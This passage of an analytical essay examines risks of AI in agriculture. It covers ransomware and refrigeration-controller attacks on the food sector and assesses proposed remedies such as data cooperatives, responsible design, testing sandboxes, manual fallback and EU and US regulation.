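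In a slow system such as a farm, the greater danger is probably an error that nobody notices. Freyhof and colleagues point out that the first sign of a wrong dose might be a poor harvest, when it is too late to correct the mistake. Stock exchanges cancelled some of the trades made during the 2010 crash, but a farmer cannot rerun a growing season.

### Ransomware in the food industry

The paper's two real cases are both ransomware attacks from 2021, in which criminals locked an organisation's computers and demanded payment. One victim was JBS, the world's largest meat processor, which paid $11 million. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (November 2026) that the attack shut some of the world's largest slaughterhouses and caused meat shortages in several countries. The failure cascaded from the company's computers to its slaughterhouses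 and then to its customers, but it was short because JBS reopened its plants within days. The single point of failure was a company with a very large share of the market, and AI had no reported part in the disruption.

The other victim was NEW Cooperative, which provides feed grain for 11 million farm animals in the United States. The attackers demanded $5.9 million. The cooperative took its systems offline and found other ways to receive grain and deliver feed, so the food shortage feared in some press reports didn't happen. The harm stayed mostly local, and again there was no sign that AI was involved.

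Such attacks have become more common. Food and Ag-ISAC, an industry body where food companies share warnings, recorded 295 ransomware incidents in the sector in 2025, 29 per cent more than in 2024. Its *State of the Threat* (2026) counts 227 from January to July 2026, up 62 per cent from 140 in the same months of 2025. These figures don't measure harm, since an attack that closes a slaughterhouse counts the same as one that locks an office computer.

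Food and Ag-ISAC also describes ransomware as largely opportunistic. Most criminals scan for any badly protected organisation, and their victims often include food companies. Hundreds of separate incidents like these resemble the top row of the table more than the bottom one. They are costly, but they don't show that the food supply has a single point of failure.

GAO concludes that greater use of technology has made American food and farming more vulnerable. Its main example is the cyberattack on JBS, which was not a failure of AI. GAO also reviewed how well the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration carried out 16 duties that Congress gave them. The agencies had met most of the cybersecurity aspects but met five requirements only partly or not at all, and both cited a shortage of resources and staff. The gaps were in sharing information and preparing for emergencies,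 and they would matter most if many firms failed on the same day.

### The refrigeration attacks of 2026

The closest real case to the paper's warning occurred on the night of 11 October 2026, when attackers tampered with refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites in France. A French government report, CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), describes heavy losses of food and at least 15 fires. The victims were mostly supermarkets, but also included small butchers, a slaughterhouse and cooperative food factories.

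Three weeks later, a second wave hit businesses in at least 11 European countries, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026). The victims included British meat suppliers and three sites of France's national blood service.

Accounts differ on whether the victims used the same make of controller. Early reports named only the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, relays a French broadcaster's report that the attackers had targeted older Danfoss software. The first official alert, CERT-FR's *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), also listed only Danfoss models.

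Poireault (2026), in *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*, soon reported that a supermarket in south-west France that used Dixell controllers had also lost its cooling. By then the official alert also named equipment from Copeland and its Dixell brand, so the attacks involved at least two manufacturers.

The November attacks again involved both manufacturers' equipment. Jyllands-Posten's *Danfoss er igen involveret i cyberangreb* (2026) reports that Danfoss confirmed its systems were involved in the second wave. Martin's *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (2026) cites a Dutch broadcaster's report that attackers also targeted Copeland equipment in Belgium. Most of the victims may still have been using Danfoss equipment, but none of these reports gives a breakdown by manufacturer.

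The victims had more in common in how they ran their equipment than in who made it. After the French attack, Danfoss and Copeland both said that the affected devices were mainly discontinued products that no longer received security updates. In *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (DomainTools Investigations, 2026), the security firm DomainTools blames poor basic security, since anyone could reach the devices over the internet. The table is based on the assumption that suppliers fail independently, but customers of both manufacturers had the same weakness, so having two manufacturers gave less protection than the table indicates.

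Poireault explains that shops connected their refrigerators because European rules require time-stamped temperature records and an alarm, and because a connection lets engineers do maintenance remotely. Neither purpose requires leaving a controller open to the whole internet.

The danger was also known. Researchers at the security firm Claroty had counted more than 2,700 exposed Danfoss devices. In an October 2025 newsletter, Danfoss told customers about earlier attacks on supermarkets in Russia and on 40 stores in Israel. It also announced a firm end to support for its old products, because continued support would bring new legal obligations to supply security updates. Martin notes that manufacturers have no legal duty to fix the devices, though EU law will set stricter requirements from December 2027.

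The manufacturer had anticipated the attacks, which counts against the view that technology does harm because people fail to foresee its effects. Much of the harm from ignoring the risk fell on other people, but incentives don't explain everything, since the shops stood to lose their stock and still left the controllers exposed. Claroty's technology chief told Poireault that security teams often overlook such devices.

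Nobody has shown that the attackers used AI. A technician near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second, which suggests automation, but an ordinary script can do that. Belgium's cybersecurity agency said in November that it didn't yet know whether the attackers had used AI. The failing devices were refrigeration controllers, not farm AI systems.

The harm was widespread, but it didn't cascade from shop to shop, because each site failed only when attackers reached it. Repairs were still harder because so many sites needed them at once. A Belgian installation firm began calling out technicians at one in the morning, and its affected units needed physical changes as well as new software. The blood service didn't lose its stored products because a separate system monitored the temperature.

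Morrison (2026), in *After the freezer hacks*, reports that a single incident is unlikely to cause general food shortages, but that an attack on shared technology or at a critical time of year could disrupt supplies significantly. It matters who carried out the attacks, because a saboteur gains by hitting many victims at once, while a criminal who wants a ransom needs only one. France blames a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard for the October attack, but its report doesn't cover the November wave. Two pro-Russian groups have claimed the supermarket attacks, and Romania's cybersecurity director does not suspect a state. DomainTools Investigations found no independent evidence that establishes who was responsible.

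### AI in attack and defence

AI may threaten the food supply sooner by helping attackers than by giving farms bad advice. Food and Ag-ISAC reports that AI is helping people find software flaws faster, and that writing sample code to exploit a flaw now takes hours instead of days. In August it expected about 66,000 newly disclosed flaws in 2026, up from roughly 48,000 in 2025. Attackers exploited only about 1 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2025, though Food and Ag-ISAC leaves open whether the share will stay that low.

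Defenders use AI to sort security alerts, detect unusual behaviour and find forgotten devices on their networks. These tools help most where someone can act on a warning quickly. But a food-processing plant cannot stop its line during the harvest to install an update, and many older controllers may have no update available.

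## The proposed remedies and whether they fit the risks

Most of the remedies Tzachor and colleagues propose apply before a product goes on sale. They want better rules for sharing farm data, wider consultation during design, and trials on supervised sites before release.

### Sharing data

Tzachor and colleagues want farm data to be FAIR (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable). One institute might record "maize" in tonnes per hectare and another "corn" in bushels per acre. An agronomist knows that 100 bushels per acre is about 6.3 tonnes per hectare, but a program that merges the two files may treat maize and corn as different crops. To follow the FAIR rules, each institute would list its data in a searchable catalogue, state how to get access, use agreed names and units, and attach a licence and a description of how staff took the measurements. Agreeing on names and units is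 the hard part, and Tzachor and colleagues report that CGIAR had made its data easier to find but still lacked common formats.

These rules help only where someone has already collected the data, and often no one has for cassava or forest farming. Sparrow and colleagues suggest that governments encourage or help with collecting local data, which fits this gap better.

The second proposal for data is the data cooperative, a member-owned organisation that stores members' data and lets them decide who may use it and on what terms. One example in the paper is the Grower Information Services Cooperative (GiSC), based in Texas. Members upload records such as yields, water use and fuel consumption, and can compare their results with the pooled figures. A board of fellow growers governs the cooperative. According to Ag Data Transparent, which certifies farm-technology companies' data practices, farmers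 own the data from their farms under GiSC's agreement and should be able to share, download and delete it.

The other American example, the Ag Data Coalition, lets farmers store their data and choose which agencies or researchers see it. It fits the definition poorly. Precision Farming Dealer's *Data Coalition Growers Join to Launch National Ag Data Cooperative* (2017) describes it as a non-profit corporation whose founders included universities, farm groups, and the tractor makers AGCO and CNH Industrial.

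Tzachor and colleagues admit that open access conflicts with paying farmers. If a company profits from farmers' data, they think the farmers should get a fair share, and payment would also encourage farmers to supply more and better data. But a high price would shut out useful projects that make no money. A licence could avoid this by treating commercial and non-commercial users differently. Development Gateway's *Data Cooperatives* (2023) describes a strict version at Salus Coop, a health data cooperative whose members allow only non-commercial health research and require free access to the findings.

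Commercial and non-commercial use may be harder to separate in farming. A charity's free chatbot may run on a commercial model, and a university's disease detector may end up in a company's sprayer. The licence would have to specify whether that company owes anything to the farmers whose photographs trained the detector. Tzachor and colleagues also suggest sharing data only within groups whose members all stand to gain, such as smallholders who grow mixed crops. That avoids arguments over price, but the data is no longer open to everyone.

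### What happened to the cooperatives

GiSC and the Ag Data Coalition agreed in 2017 to combine their platforms, five years before the paper presented them as separate examples. The coalition still had a representative at a meeting in June 2025, according to Portland State University's *Meeting Summary* (2025). It is less clear whether GiSC is still active. Texas Tech University's undated page *Hub Tenant* lists it at a research park in Lubbock.

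The meeting was part of a newer project, the National Agricultural Producers Data Cooperative. According to University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *UNL faculty continue leadership in creation of national ag data network*, the project is federally funded and builds partly on the coalition's work. Although its name refers to producers, a university leads it. Seven of the ten people at the June meeting came from universities, two from companies and one from the coalition.

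Development Gateway points out that data cooperatives struggle partly because they cannot sell shares to investors, which makes it hard to pay for software before they have many members. JoinData, a Dutch cooperative that Development Gateway considers successful, charges each member 50 euros a year. In *What makes and breaks Data Cooperatives*, Petreski, Marjanovic and Cheong (2025) compared six cooperatives and identified four likely influences on their survival: funding, local circumstances, the incentives they offer members, and dependence on large technology companies.

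State support may not be enough either. The French government backed Agdatahub, a platform launched in 2020 that let farmers control who received their data. It went into liquidation at the end of 2024. Eustache, in *Sharing agricultural data*, blames a shortage of practical uses, weak incentives to share, competition from established firms and public funding that didn't last. A pool of data becomes useful once many farmers have joined, so farmers have little reason to join early.

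### Responsible design

For the design stage, Tzachor and colleagues adapt responsible research and innovation, a framework developed by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten. The paper lists several measures under each of the framework's four parts, and the table shows one from each.

| Part | Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Scenario exercises that feed into design | Foresee harms such as soil damage from software tuned for yield |
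| Reflexivity | Anthropologists and ethicists working in AI laboratories | Question the developers' assumptions about what to measure |
| Inclusion | Paid small-group discussions with randomly chosen smallholders | Hear from farmers with no internet access |
| Responsiveness | Moratoria on high-risk systems | Hold back systems that could, for example, cause excessive fertilisation over large areas |

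The first three measures produce information, which helps most with harms that developers have overlooked. For example, an anthropologist might notice that a program treats family labour as free.

These remedies do less about known harms. Tzachor and colleagues also propose codes of conduct that put ecological integrity above yield. In the hypothetical wheat field, a developer following such a code would recommend 140 kg of nitrogen instead of 180 kg. Each customer would lose $48 a hectare and could switch to a rival's software. The code would work only if every developer had to follow it or if someone compensated the farmers.

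Tzachor and colleagues want legislation to provide for a moratorium, with institutions assessing the risks first. A moratorium would bind developers, but it is poorly suited to controlling nitrogen, because farmers would keep spreading fertiliser without the software.

### Trials before release

The paper's "digital sandboxes" are supervised, low-risk sites, part physical and part simulated, where developers would test farm AI. White-hat hackers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, would look for weaknesses. The sites would share anonymised reports of failures so that other developers could learn from them. Systems that did well would then move in stages towards general use. Governments could provide public farmland for the trials and temporarily waive some rules.

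Tzachor and colleagues give two examples. The Hands Free Hectare project at Harper Adams University in England tests autonomous farm machines on real crops. The AI Lab at Makerere University in Uganda uses machine learning to predict the spread of plant diseases. Both are research projects, and neither approves products for sale.

A sandbox is well suited to finding a faulty sprayer. If the fault appears on 1 per cent of working days, the chance of seeing it at least once in 300 days of trials is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. But those trials cannot show how many farms would fail on the same day, because measuring the correlation between farms requires watching more than one. If a shared supplier has a 1 per cent chance of failing each season, ten seasons of trials have a 90 per cent chance of passing without a failure, and even if the supplier did fail, the testers would see only their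 own machines stop.

Short trials can also miss slow harms. In the Arkansas soybean trial, testers who stopped after one season, before the escaped weeds had multiplied, might well have recommended the low-sensitivity setting.

Staged rollout comes closer to dealing with shared failures. If a company releases a system to 100 farms, then 1,000, then all of them, a common fault may show up while it affects only a few farms. But Tzachor and colleagues discuss this only for new products, and software keeps changing after its release. The CrowdStrike crash came from an update, so companies would need to stage their updates too. Engineers could also use the simulated part of a sandbox to test for shared failures, by connecting thousands of virtual farms to one server and then switching it off, but the paper does not propose this.

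White-hat testing would find some weaknesses, but someone still has to fix them. The exposed refrigeration controllers, for example, were a known problem before the attacks of 2026. A test on the manufacturer's premises could also easily miss a weakness in how customers connect their devices.

Europe's closest equivalent to the paper's proposed sandboxes is agrifoodTEF, a network of test sites for farm AI and robots with ten national hubs. A company describes its product, and the network's experts design a test plan, run trials in controlled and real conditions, and give the company an independent report. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* puts the budget of each network, including those for health care and manufacturing, at 40 to 60 million euros, with the EU and its member states sharing the cost.

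In one agrifoodTEF project, a camera system called AgroWizard measured up to 10,000 trees an hour, against a few hundred by hand, according to Futurium's *agrifoodTEF, where Europe tests its AI future*. The project also asked 25 people from industry, research and policy about its legal and ethical side. The network offers these services free or at a reduced price, and its stated aim is to speed up adoption. Companies choose whether to use the network, and its description of the service mentions no duty to publish failures, although Tzachor and colleagues wanted sandboxes to share them.

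### Dependence on a few suppliers

Tzachor and colleagues warn about centralised points of failure but propose nothing aimed directly at them. They don't mention backup systems, manual fallback or a requirement that machines keep working without a connection. Some of their measures might help indirectly. Common data formats make it easier to change supplier, and training in open-source tools could help new suppliers start up. But one of the two tools they name for this training, Core ML, is Apple's software for its own devices.

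Manual fallback would fit the risk much better. If one supplier serves 1,000 farms and nine in ten can carry on by hand or with their last saved settings, the supplier's failure stops 100 farms instead of 1,000. Fallback does not make failures rarer, but it reduces the harm they do, whether the cause is an attack, a bad update or a solar storm. NEW Cooperative used manual fallback to keep feed moving after its ransomware attack. Fallback costs money, and it works only if farm workers still know how to do the job without the software.

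### What the law requires

The European Union has gone some way towards requiring risk assessment before release, but mostly to make machines safe for people. Its AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explains that AI can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. An example would be the program that stops a driverless tractor when someone walks in front of it.

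Farm vehicles, however, are listed in a part of Annex I to the European Union's AI Act that covers products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The Act instead requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules for AI in tractors, as DATUREX's *Amendment to Regulation (EU) No 167/2013* shows.

An amendment in July 2026 moved other machinery into the same part of the annex. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Commission must now write AI requirements into machinery law, to apply from 2 August 2028. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, already provides for an outside body to check machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning.

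These rules mostly don't cover software that only gives advice. A program that recommends 180 kg of nitrogen is not a safety component, and farm advice is not among the sensitive uses, such as education and hiring, that the AI Act lists separately. Its developer could volunteer for a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI under official supervision. But Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set up sandboxes.

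Federal policy in the United States is looser. In *How U.S. Federal Artificial Intelligence (AI) policy is shaping agrifood systems*, Baerlocher, McCord and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine federal documents issued up to September 2025 and found no overarching framework for AI in agriculture. Only 11 of the 140 statements they analysed concerned precision agriculture. One of the documents, a Senate bill, would establish voluntary standards for precision agriculture. Baerlocher and colleagues also identified cybersecurity as a gap and found that the documents did not explicitly address farmers' data rights.

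### The cost of waiting

Delay also harms people, which is why Sparrow and colleagues count forgone benefits as a risk. If a regulator had delayed the phone service in Odisha, for example, rice farmers would have gone without its benefits during that time.

The cost of a delay can be weighed against the harm it prevents. Suppose an advice service is worth $10 a year to each of a million farmers, so delaying its release for a six-month trial costs them $5 million. If a serious fault would destroy $100 million of crops and the trial would catch half of such faults, the trial is worth its cost only if the chance of a serious fault is above 10 per cent. If a one-month trial caught just as many, the threshold would fall below 2 per cent.

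Tzachor and colleagues could reply that a good test does not have to take long or keep a product from everyone. Researchers can check a forecast against past weather without waiting for another monsoon, and the first farmers in a staged rollout benefit while the trial continues. The reply is weaker for fertiliser and weed control, because their effects take at least a season to appear.

Compulsory testing could also worsen dependence on a few suppliers. A large manufacturer can spread the cost of a test over thousands of machines, but a small one may have to drop out of the market. CEMA (2024), the association of European farm-machinery makers, complained that the AI Act's risk classes could burden manufacturers unnecessarily. Subsidised testing, such as that offered by agrifoodTEF, partly answers this objection.

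### Who should lead

Fairbairn, Faxon and colleagues (2025), in *Digital agriculture will perpetuate injustice unless led from the grassroots*, place digital farming in a history of uneven rural development and argue that innovation should centre on the needs, knowledge and priorities of the communities who work the land. On this view, it is not enough to invite farmers to comment on a product that someone else has chosen to build.

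Tzachor and colleagues also propose community-led design, and cite a workshop at Bangladesh Agricultural University where people can build their own machines. But many of their other measures, such as opinion polls, citizens' juries and seats on committees, let farmers give their views without letting them make the decisions. A developer can listen to a citizens' jury and release the product anyway. Members of a data cooperative have real power because they can refuse to hand over their data, but cooperatives have had trouble staying in business.

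Leadership by farmers would not solve every problem either. Farmers who designed their own nitrogen software might still choose the most profitable dose and let others bear the pollution. The communities who work the land include both landowners and hired workers, who may want different things from a machine that replaces labour. Letting communities set the agenda also takes time, so fully meeting this objection would add to the delay that worries Sparrow and colleagues.
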